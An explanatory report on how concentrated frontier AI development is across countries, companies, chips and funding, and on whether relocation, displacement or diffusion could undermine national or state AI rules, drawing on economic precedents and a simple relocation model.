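# Whether frontier AI development will stay concentrated in a few places, and what that means for jurisdiction-based rules

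## Where frontier AI is developed and what a jurisdiction-based rule is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In late 2026 the term covers the newest models in families such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A small number of companies build these systems, almost all of them American or Chinese, and much existing and proposed AI law depends on that concentration. A legislature can supervise a few companies in known locations far more easily than an industry spread across the world. This report is about how long legislatures will keep that advantage. They could lose it if funding runs out, a strict law drives companies away, or the technology becomes cheap enough to develop almost anywhere.

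A developer is a company or other body that trains frontier AI models. It makes a model in a training run, during which thousands of specialized chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters (also called weights) until the model does well on its training data. The largest models with published figures have around a trillion parameters. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, leading developers train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are fragments of words, and a run can last more than 100 days. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and then to run it for users. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

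Stocks of chips need a different unit, because one chip may do several times the work of another. *AI Chip Owners*, a database of estimates from the nonprofit Epoch AI, converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software, so it is a rough guide to a chip's actual performance.

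Compute gets this much attention because more of it has so far produced better models. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe a common belief among technology executives that whoever has the most computing power will build the most advanced systems.

The ranking of AI developers varies by week and by test, but the same few companies keep appearing in it. In September 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. By November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached the top of the same index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. A second ranking, Arena,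 is based on blind votes by users, so it measures taste as much as ability. In the Arena table for 16 to 22 November, reprinted in the Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic hold the top ten places and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd. But on Arena's separate list for web design work, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is ninth.

### Concentration, layer by layer

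"Concentrated" has a different answer for offices, machines, owners, factories and money, and the answers do not all point to the same country.

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive to the south, so four of the leading American developers are in one metropolitan region. SpaceX is based in Texas. Moonshot and Z.ai are based in Beijing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its head office in London, so Britain hosts a significant part of frontier AI development under a Californian owner.

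There are few good figures on where the researchers work. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in big hubs* found that ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of American generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023, and that the San Francisco Bay Area alone had nearly a quarter. Those figures are old and include jobs at firms that only use the technology. Frontier research is probably more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country but is attracting new talent at the lowest rate in over a decade. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

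Published research is more widely spread than any other part of AI development, and China leads in volume and citations, but the United States produces more notable models. Stanford HAI, working from Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models, counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) produced the most. Companies made 87 of the 95 models on the list, and universities working alone made one. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being highly cited. The national counts are based on the institutional affiliations of each model's authors. Britain is credited with only one model for the year, which seems low given DeepMind's presence in London. Training compute is more concentrated than the model counts suggest. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the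 estimated compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

The United States has 5,427 data centers by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* lists Germany (529), Britain (523) and China (449) next in the same survey. This is the weakest of the location figures because it counts a modest server building the same as a campus that draws as much power as a city. It ranks Germany above China, for example, though China is widely thought to have more AI capacity.

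Counting chips is a better way to see where frontier AI is developed. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15% (a GPU is the type of chip Nvidia sells, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together). Germany, Japan and France, once important in supercomputing, had become marginal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the estimate, states that the shares refer to its own dataset, which covers only the clusters the researchers found. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, has used the same data and warns that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, since China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

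Epoch AI has since built a new database, described on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that follows chips through customs records and adds each country's domestic production. By this method, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 72% is not directly comparable with the earlier 75%, because the earlier figure is a share of known clusters and the new one is a share of traded and domestically made chips. Within the new series, the American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly numbers, gives 60 to 63% for 2022 through 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were slower.

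Customs records miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's world total is 17.1 million, so China's true share of usable compute could be around 15%. That is about 1.5 times the customs figure, but still a small fraction of the American share.

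In the United States, the machines are mostly in different places from the researchers. Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) lists five sites expected to reach a gigawatt of power in 2026, none of them in California. They include Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, a Microsoft site in Fayetteville, Georgia, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Thirteen large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. The biggest Chinese projects are much smaller, as far as outsiders can see. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

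Who owns AI compute is a separate question from where it is located. Five American hyperscalers, or companies with very large numbers of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The hyperscalers' 71% share is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States more or less by coincidence, since American hyperscalers commonly build abroad and some of the chips in the United States belong to companies outside the top five.

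The owner is often not the user either. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The chain from owner to user can be long. When Epoch AI catalogued the Abilene site in 2025, it expected Oracle to lease the cluster from the builders and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. A similar split is coming between countries. The Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with American firms, so the chips would be in the UAE while at least some of the companies in charge of them would be under US jurisdiction.

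Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer, and most of it takes place outside the United States and China. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, though it began operating a plant in the United States in 2025. Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, designs them in California and has TSMC make them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. China's alternative is Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

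AI spending is also uneven, though the size of the gap depends on whose money one counts. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into China, but *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. Capital spending by the large technology companies is probably a fairer measure, since it pays for the data centers directly. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and China's main players $102 billion. Other rich countries are barely competing. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), from the economics newsletter Apricitas, found that investment in computers was still below its 2022 high in Canada and Britain and was not accelerating rapidly in the European Union or Japan.

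| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Location of AI compute supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Capital spending of large technology companies, 2026 projection (Heffernan) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 |
| Number of data centers, 2025 (La Nación) | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
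| Private AI investment, 2025 (Heffernan) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

The American lead is narrowest in finished models and much wider in all the inputs to them. China produces more models than its share of chips would lead one to expect, which is an early sign that controlling the inputs does not always mean controlling the capability.

### Rules and their hooks

A jurisdiction-based rule is a rule made by a single state, country or bloc that covers only activities with a stated link to that jurisdiction. This link is the rule's legal hook. For instance, a law might apply to models trained inside the territory, to models sold there regardless of origin, or to anyone who uses chips designed there.

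The layers matter because each gives a different government a basis for authority. Suppose OpenAI designs a model in San Francisco, trains it at Abilene on chips from Taiwan, and sells it in Paris. California can claim authority over the company, Texas over the site, and the European Union over the sale. The United States government can claim authority over everything except the factory in Taiwan and the customer in France, and it has some leverage over the factory because the chip designs are American. A rule that applies to the wrong layer can fail to cover a company even within the government's own jurisdiction. For example, a law that placed duties only on the owners of AI chips would cover Amazon and Google but not Anthropic, which rents chips from them.

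The case for relying on such rules has three premises:

1. Frontier AI work is concentrated in a few places.
2. It will stay where it is.
3. A rule of that place reaches it.

If all three hold, one legislature, or two or three acting together, can govern frontier AI without a global treaty. The figures above support only the first. They support it well at the national level, since two countries have almost everything except the chip factories, but less well at the state level, since no single American state has both the laboratories and the machines.

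The second premise is harder to meet than it looks, because development has to stay in the jurisdiction after the rule takes effect. The American share of new compute rose in years when American developers faced few binding limits on what they could train, so the rise is weak evidence of what they would do under strict limits.

The chips already installed also do little to keep frontier AI development where it is. Epoch AI estimates in its *AI chips* pages that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, half of all installed computing power is less than nine months old, and today's chips would make up only about 16% of the total in two years. Developers and their suppliers could therefore change where computing power is concentrated by placing the next few orders in another country, without moving any existing chips. This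 assumes that growth continues and that the other country could supply the power and buildings on time, which is a large assumption.

### Three ways for the work not to stay

The second premise can fail in three ways that people often lump together as "AI will just go elsewhere".

Relocation happens when a developer moves its work out of the jurisdiction. Displacement happens when the developer stays but the rule slows it down, so rivals elsewhere gain ground. Diffusion happens when a given capability becomes available to more actors in more places, because it gets cheaper or somebody publishes it.

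A hypothetical American law forbidding training runs above a certain size could fail to control frontier AI in three ways. Relocation would occur if OpenAI moved its next run and the people in charge of it to Abu Dhabi. Displacement would occur if OpenAI obeyed and Moonshot passed it within a year. The law would still bind OpenAI, but it would no longer bind the leader. Diffusion would occur if, after some years, a small company anywhere could use a modest cluster to build a model as capable as the ones the law was meant to prevent. This could happen even if every leading developer stayed in California and complied.

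Relocation and displacement would both show up in figures like the ones above, as a change in headquarters or in the ranking of developers. Diffusion might not, because those figures track who is in front and who owns the most, and the frontier can remain as concentrated as ever while last year's frontier capabilities spread everywhere. A government can tolerate diffusion for a while if its rule is aimed at the most powerful system in the world, but not if the rule is meant to keep a specific dangerous ability out of general circulation.

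A forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, already contains much of this structure in compressed form. A crux here is a question whose answer would change one's conclusion. Stein-Perlman worries that regulation might slow American developers more than foreign ones, and separates what determines the size of this effect from what determines how bad it would be. Displacement gets the most space: how far behind China is, how well export controls (laws that require a license to send listed goods abroad) would deny it chips, and how committed it would be to the frontier with the chips it had. The diffusion question is how much American progress helps Chinese progress through published research and leaks. The relocation question is whether an American lab could "effectively move" to escape the rules. Stein-Perlman often uses "China" to mean any foreign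 state, and notes that for the relocation question it includes Canada.

The post calls two of these questions particularly important: whether developers would move, and how far the United States could apply its rules abroad. Applying rules abroad falls under the third premise, but it would also partly support the second premise, because developers would have much less reason to leave if the rules still applied to them. Stein-Perlman had no answer to either question and asked readers who knew more to get in touch.

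The post is right that many rules, such as incident reporting and clearer liability for harm, would not slow anyone much. These rules pose little problem for the second premise because they give developers little reason to leave. The same is true of a rule that only requires what the leading labs already do, though such a rule would add little safety. The premise is therefore in doubt mainly for rules that would place a real burden on developers, such as strong limits on large training runs, and supporters of those rules most need it to hold.

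One reader replied that a lab leaving the United States would still have to find computing power, and that geography and economics limit where very large data centers make sense. The reader considered Canada and Mexico plausible destinations, but thought Canada was somewhat likely to copy American legislation if the United States pressed for it. In that case, a developer that moved to Canada might face the same rule there.

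## What keeps an industry in one place

The second premise depends on the industry's durability, meaning its ability to stay in a place, or return to it, after a shock such as a war, a financial crash or a costly new law. Even a concentrated industry, with almost every company's offices in one city, may be fairly easy to dislodge, depending on why the companies are there.

Sometimes an industry stays in one place because the place has lasting advantages, such as a harbor, cheap power or reliable courts. If a shock drives companies away but leaves these advantages intact, they or similar companies will eventually return. In other cases, companies stay mainly because the others do. Each would do just as well in another city if the whole industry moved there together, but none wants to move alone. Such a cluster can survive many small shocks, but a shock large enough to move most of it will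 move it permanently, because companies will then stay in the new city for the same reason they stayed in the old one.

In calm times, it is hard to tell which kind of durability an industry has. *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on 29 disruptive technologies, including machine learning and AI. The places that pioneered a technology kept the most valuable work for a long time, while lower-skill jobs gradually spread. This is a decent reason to expect San Francisco to keep frontier research if little changes, but a much weaker reason to expect that under a strict law, because either kind of durability could explain why the pioneers kept their lead.

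### What companies gain from being close together

An agglomeration advantage is what a company gains each year from being near its industry's workers, suppliers, investors and rivals. The idea goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall in 1890, and most of his reasoning applies to AI.

The shared labor market is probably the most important part. A developer in San Francisco that needs somebody with experience of very large training runs can hire from several rivals nearby, and a researcher who falls out with an employer can change jobs without moving house. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI. New workers keep arriving, partly because the area has Stanford and Berkeley, which Muro and colleagues call the world's two top universities in AI research. A company that relocates can't take this labor pool with it, however much it spends.

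Knowledge also passes between companies. Marshall wrote that in an industrial district the mysteries of the trade are "in the air", so that people pick them up from their neighbors. In AI, the relevant knowledge is mostly what developers don't publish, such as which mixtures of training data worked, which promising ideas failed, or how to keep thousands of chips running together for months. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change employers, and they let some of it slip in conversation. Published papers don't give anyone a reason to live in a particular place, because people everywhere can read them at the same time.

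Specialized suppliers do less to keep AI development in one place than they do for industries like car manufacturing. Frontier developers depend heavily on chip factories and data centers, but the factories are mostly in Taiwan and the largest data centers are mostly far from California, so developers already buy their main supplies from a distance. Being close is more useful for the engineers who work with a developer's staff to design chips and cloud systems.

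The remaining attraction is investors, who tend to back people they can meet, even though money crosses borders easily. A founder near many investors can also get a second opinion quickly. According to Fortune (2026), 1,953 newly funded AI companies started in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Being near investors probably matters more to a new company than to a leading developer such as OpenAI, which can get a meeting with investors anywhere in the world.

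For several years, the best-known estimate of how much these advantages are worth came from Moretti (2021), who followed 109,846 American inventors through their patents in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*. Inventors in larger clusters of their own field patented more, with an elasticity of 0.0676. Doubling the size of a cluster was associated with about 5% more patents per inventor, and a tenfold increase with about 17% more. To argue that the clusters caused the difference, Moretti looked at what happened to inventors who moved between cities. He also used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in cluster size that should be unrelated to local conditions. In this case, it was growth in the number of inventors that the same firms employed in other cities.

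Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, found errors in both tests. The test on movers did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. The code for the instrument did not sort the data by city, so it calculated some "changes over time" by subtracting one city's figure from another's. When Wiebe corrected each test, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that clusters have no effect, since errors in recording who moved where could hide a real one. But the tests no longer support a causal interpretation of the correlation, which could arise because promising inventors choose big clusters.

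Wiebe's plain-language account, *Moretti replication published in AER*, lists eight smaller problems, two of which matter for AI. After the corrections, the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in the largest clusters, which would favor the Bay Area if the link were causal. However, patent quality, measured by citations, falls as clusters grow. Large clusters may simply contain large firms that file many patents for use in lawsuits.

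Newer evidence is more favorable to Marshall. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) studied what happens to local inventors when a top inventor (someone in the top 5% by patents over the previous ten years) moves in. Because top inventors tend to move to places that are already doing well, Murata and Nakajima used tax differences between American states to predict who would move, which isolates moves that had little to do with the destination's prospects. From 9,178 moves between 1977 and 2009, they estimate that one additional top inventor raised local patenting by 6%. The gain was still 4% among inventors who had never worked with the newcomer and did not share an employer, and this part corresponds to knowledge in the air.

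That 6% can't apply everywhere. The Santa Clara area, which covers most of Silicon Valley, received about 22 top inventors a year. At 6% each, compounded, they would have more than tripled local patenting compared with a year without arrivals, which is not believable. The estimate is probably more accurate for ordinary places than for Silicon Valley, which matters most for AI. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI research, since developers may prefer to keep training methods secret. The agglomeration advantage in AI is very likely real, because companies keep paying Bay Area salaries and rents when they could open offices in cheaper cities, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

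### What can move and what cannot

A model's weights are the easiest thing to move. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Money is nearly as easy to move. Senior researchers are harder to move because they have families, mortgages and preferences about where to live, but a developer has few enough of them that it could offer each a generous sum to relocate. Some would refuse, and a nearby competitor would gladly hire them.

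Power plants, transmission lines and data centers stay where they are, and building replacements abroad can take years. This limits their owners more than the companies that use them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so either could in principle let a contract in Texas expire and sign the next one in Norway or Abu Dhabi, if a provider there had enough chips and power. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that substitute capacity could become available within a few years.

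A developer can also split its operations between places. Research teams already work far from the machines they use, so a company could train its next model abroad while its staff stayed in San Francisco, or move its headquarters and keep renting American data centers. Training would probably move first, since it gains little from being near other companies' training, and the research team last, since it gains the most from being near other research teams.

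The local labor pool can't move as a unit, but it can shrink. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply. Stanford HAI's figures imply that arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year before the latest count, so roughly half of the decline since 2017 happened in the most recent year.

American visa policy is an obvious possible cause of the 80% fall in AI researchers moving to the United States, but how much it contributed is unknown. The figures count arrivals, and a researcher who didn't arrive may have failed to get a visa, decided not to apply, or taken a better job in Beijing. A general decline in migration explains part of the fall at most. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, reports that international moves by people with PhDs fell 19% in a year, with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe.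 That group is much broader than AI researchers, but the gap between the two declines suggests that something more specific to AI or to the United States also contributed.

The drop in immigration affects where developers locate only slowly. More AI researchers still enter the United States than leave it, Fortune notes, but the net gain is much smaller than before. If inflow stays this low for a decade, American developers will have less reason to stay, even if no legislature passes a strict AI law. A company that depends on foreign researchers may also open an office abroad to employ those it can't bring in, which would make a later move cheaper.

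### Evidence from bombed cities, airports and universities

No government has yet disrupted frontier AI enough to show how hard the industry is to move, so the evidence comes from economists' studies of wars and borders. These made places more or less attractive for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects.

The classic study, Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), uses the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether temporary shocks have permanent effects on city populations. The bombing destroyed almost half of all structures in 66 cities, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the population there homeless. About 80% of the 303 cities in the data were almost untouched, which makes them a good comparison group. Davis and Weinstein measured how much the bombing reduced each city's population growth between 1940 and 1947, then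 checked whether the city made up for it later. The coefficient in their regression would be 0 if the effect was permanent and −1 if cities recovered fully.

The coefficient was −1.05 by 1960, so the typical city had returned to its former relative size within 15 years. Heavily bombed cities might have been growing faster before the war, so Davis and Weinstein controlled for prewar growth. With that control, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Government spending explains little of the recovery, because Japan spent little on rebuilding particular cities and gave rural areas more aid for each building destroyed.

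A more serious objection is that most of the missing residents were refugees, who may have gone home out of attachment rather than for any advantage the city had. Davis and Weinstein answer this with Hiroshima, where the bomb killed over 20% of the population. Returning refugees could not replace the dead, and other Japanese had little wish to move there, yet the city still returned to its prewar growth trend. They conclude that lasting advantages, such as a plain or access to the sea, largely determine which places are densely populated, and that agglomeration helps determine how dense they become. The share of Japan's population living in the five largest regions rose from 25% in 1920 to 41% in 1998, as the country industrialized.

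Much of the evidence from Japanese cities' recovery after wartime bombing doesn't apply to a legislature trying to keep its AI industry. OpenAI doesn't benefit from geographic advantages such as San Francisco's harbor. The bombing was also temporary, and by 1946 a factory owner in Osaka had no reason to fear another raid. The recovery therefore shows little about whether companies would put up with a law that imposes costs every year. It is more relevant to a brief crash in funding, but even there the evidence concerns whole cities, which can keep their population while losing a particular industry.

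For a single industry with heavy investment in one place, German aviation is the better comparison. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) examines why the country's air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt. In 1937, Berlin had the largest airport in Europe and handled 30.8% of German passengers, against 9.5% for Frankfurt. Then the Allies divided Germany, leaving West Berlin surrounded by East Germany. Frankfurt overtook it by 1960, and by 1988 the two had almost exactly swapped places, with 36.5% of West German passengers using Frankfurt and 8.4% using Berlin. After Germany reunified in 1990, Berlin regained its hinterland and soon the government as well, but the hub did not return, and Berlin's share drifted slightly down through 2002, when the data end.

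Perhaps Frankfurt had simply become the better location. Redding and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

- In every other European country they examined, the largest airport in 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it served the largest city. Germany was the exception on both counts.
- About 5.1 million passengers departing from Berlin in 2002 had started their journey within 50 kilometers of the airport, compared with 4.6 million in Frankfurt. Frankfurt led only because so many others changed planes there or traveled more than 50 kilometers to reach it.
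- Moving the hub would have changed profits by too little to justify the expense. A gain of 2.5 million passengers a year, for example, would be worth around €0.9 billion in total, while new terminals in Berlin with at most a third of the necessary capacity would cost around €2 billion.

Frankfurt's original advantage seems to have been partly luck. The American military chose the city as its European air terminal in 1948, and the airport gained a second runway during the Berlin airlift.

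Like an air hub, an AI cluster is more useful to each participant when more of the others are there, so frontier AI could probably move permanently too. It is less clear what would cause such a move. It took a blockade and a border that lasted over 40 years to move Berlin's hub, and Frankfurt still didn't pass Berlin until 1960. Hardly any AI law would isolate San Francisco that much. But AI developers have less old investment holding them in place, because AI chips are outdated within a few years, while runways last for decades. A move also depends on how long companies expect the new conditions to last. In West German polls in the 1980s, fewer than 10% of respondents expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had good reason to invest as if Berlin would stay cut off. Companies that expect the next legislature to repeal an AI law would have less reason to move.

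Both studies leave open whether people or equipment matter more. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that people mattered more in German science by comparing the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of the wartime bombing of their buildings. Losing 10% of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varies) in the short run, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, about a quarter as much, and that loss did not persist.

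For AI, this suggests that losing the senior researchers would do more lasting damage than losing a few data centers. The difference in persistence probably carries over, because a rich company can order new chips much faster than it can assemble a new research team. The ratio almost certainly doesn't, because a theoretical physicist in the 1930s could work with a blackboard, whereas an AI researcher can't do much frontier research without tens of thousands of chips.

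### When a company would leave

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. It needs five quantities:

- A is the yearly advantage of the place over the best alternative, including the agglomeration advantage.
- C is the yearly cost of the place's rule to the company.
- C′ is the part of that cost that follows the company after it leaves, for example because the rule also applies to anything it sells in its old market.
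- M is the one-off cost of moving, including lost time and staff who refuse to go.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less the company values a dollar next year than a dollar today.

By leaving, the company saves C − C′ each year and gives up A. If this continues indefinitely, the value today of the whole stream is the yearly amount divided by r. Moving therefore pays when

(C − C′ − A) / r > M

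Suppose that A = 2, C = 3, C′ = 0 and M = 5, all invented figures in billions of dollars, and that r = 10%. Leaving saves the company $3 billion a year and gives up $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion a year. That gain is worth $10 billion today, which is more than the $5 billion cost of moving, so the company leaves. If C′ is 2.5 instead, leaving saves only $0.5 billion a year and still gives up $2 billion a year, so the company stays.

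The inequality also gives the most that a rule can cost before the company leaves. Moving pays when C − C′ is greater than A + rM, which in this example is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 billion a year. The place's yearly advantage counts in full, but at a discount rate of 10% a moving cost of 5 billion counts as only half a billion a year. Expensive data centers and broken leases therefore hold a company back less than their price suggests. But a company that thinks the next few years will decide the contest may use a discount rate of 30%. A net saving of 1 billion a year is then worth only about 3.3 billion, less than the cost of moving, so the company stays. The expected life of the rule also matters. At a discount rate of 10%, the same saving doesn't repay the move until the eighth year, so a company that expected repeal within seven years would stay.

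So far A has been fixed, regardless of what other companies do. Suppose instead that only 0.5 billion of the 2 billion comes from the place itself, and the other 1.5 billion comes from having the rest of the industry nearby. If the other companies regroup in another country, the 1.5 billion is available there, and A becomes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 billion. The last two rows of the table show the effect under a somewhat milder rule.

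| Invented case (billions of dollars) | A | C | C′ | r | Value of leaving | Moving cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 5 | Leaves |
| Most of the rule's cost follows the company | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 10% | −15 | 5 | Stays |
| Company in a hurry | 2 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 3.3 | 5 | Stays |
| Milder rule, the others stay | 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Stays |
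| Milder rule, the others have left | −1 | 2.2 | 0 | 10% | 32 | 5 | Leaves |

Under the same milder rule, the company stays if its neighbors stay and leaves if they leave. A legislature could see no departures for years and wrongly conclude that its industry was secure, when each company was waiting for another to go first. If the companies did leave, repealing the rule might not bring them back. Even with C at zero, a company returning alone would lose 1 billion a year by leaving its new neighbors, much as an airline would have lost connecting passengers by moving back to Berlin.

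The real values for frontier AI are unknown, and the split of A between the place and the neighbors is perhaps the hardest to estimate. The split also depends on the size of the place. For San Francisco, most of A probably comes from the neighbors. For the United States, more of it comes from things that would remain if a few companies left, such as a huge domestic market, strong universities and plenty of land for data centers. A strict Californian law could therefore push the industry out of the state for good, even if a federal law that cost companies the same amount would not push it out of the country.

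## What a withdrawal of funding would do

A developer can escape at least part of a strict law by moving, but moving only helps with a shortage of money if money is easier to get elsewhere. If investors everywhere stopped believing that AI would be profitable, OpenAI would be no better off in Abu Dhabi than in San Francisco, so it would probably stay and spend less.

A sharp fall in funding can shrink frontier AI, leaving fewer large training runs and fewer people working on them, or spread it out, so that a larger share of the remaining work happens outside the current centers. A worldwide fall in investment mostly shrinks it, while a fall in one country can do both.

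Heffernan cites projections for 2026 in which American companies account for 88% of the combined spending of large American and Chinese technology companies. If companies in both countries halved their spending, the American share would still be 88%. If only the American companies did, it would fall to 79%. American spending would have to drop by 87%, with no drop in China, for the two countries to spend the same amount. The ranking of models could change well before that point, because the American lead in finished models is far narrower than the lead in spending.

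### Britain after 1973 and Silicon Valley after 2000

Something close to a one-country withdrawal of AI funding has happened before, in Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the state body that paid for much of the country's academic AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but argued that work on general-purpose robots had delivered little. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows far faster than the size of the problem.

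The council cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities. Edinburgh had been one of the world's leading centers, and its work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, ended. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for the United States and later Canada, where he did much of his work on the neural networks behind today's models. The British government returned to funding AI in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a five-year computing effort started in response to Japanese competition. But Britain had no leading AI company until DeepMind, which was founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014.

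This is an imperfect test because American military funding for academic AI also fell in the mid-1970s. But the American field was larger and had more than one source of money. British researchers depended so heavily on a single council that one unfavorable report could do lasting damage.

The dot-com crash of 2000 was much closer to a worldwide withdrawal. The Nasdaq index, which contains most large American technology companies, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, and Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, lost roughly a fifth of its jobs. But no other place had the money to attract the valley's companies. The Neuer Markt, the German stock exchange for young technology companies, lost over 90% of its value and closed in 2003.

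Silicon Valley shrank after the dot-com crash and then recovered in the same place. It received about a third of American venture capital at the peak of the boom and closer to 40% a decade later. Google moved into a Mountain View campus that the struggling computer maker Silicon Graphics had left, and Facebook, which began in Massachusetts, moved to Palo Alto in 2004. This is a more reassuring precedent for a brief crash in AI funding than the recovery of Japan's bombed cities, because it involved a technology cluster in the same region. The comparison is imperfect because Silicon Valley had thousands of companies in 2000, while frontier AI has a handful, so the failure of two could remove a large part of the field.

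### Who pays for frontier AI in 2026

Payments from customers now cover almost all of Anthropic's spending. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI also has a large consumer business, with about 100 million people paying for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

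The third-quarter results show how far Anthropic and OpenAI could fund themselves from customer revenue alone. Anthropic's figures come from its amended stock market filing, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

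| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Share of spending not covered by revenue | 52% | 3% |
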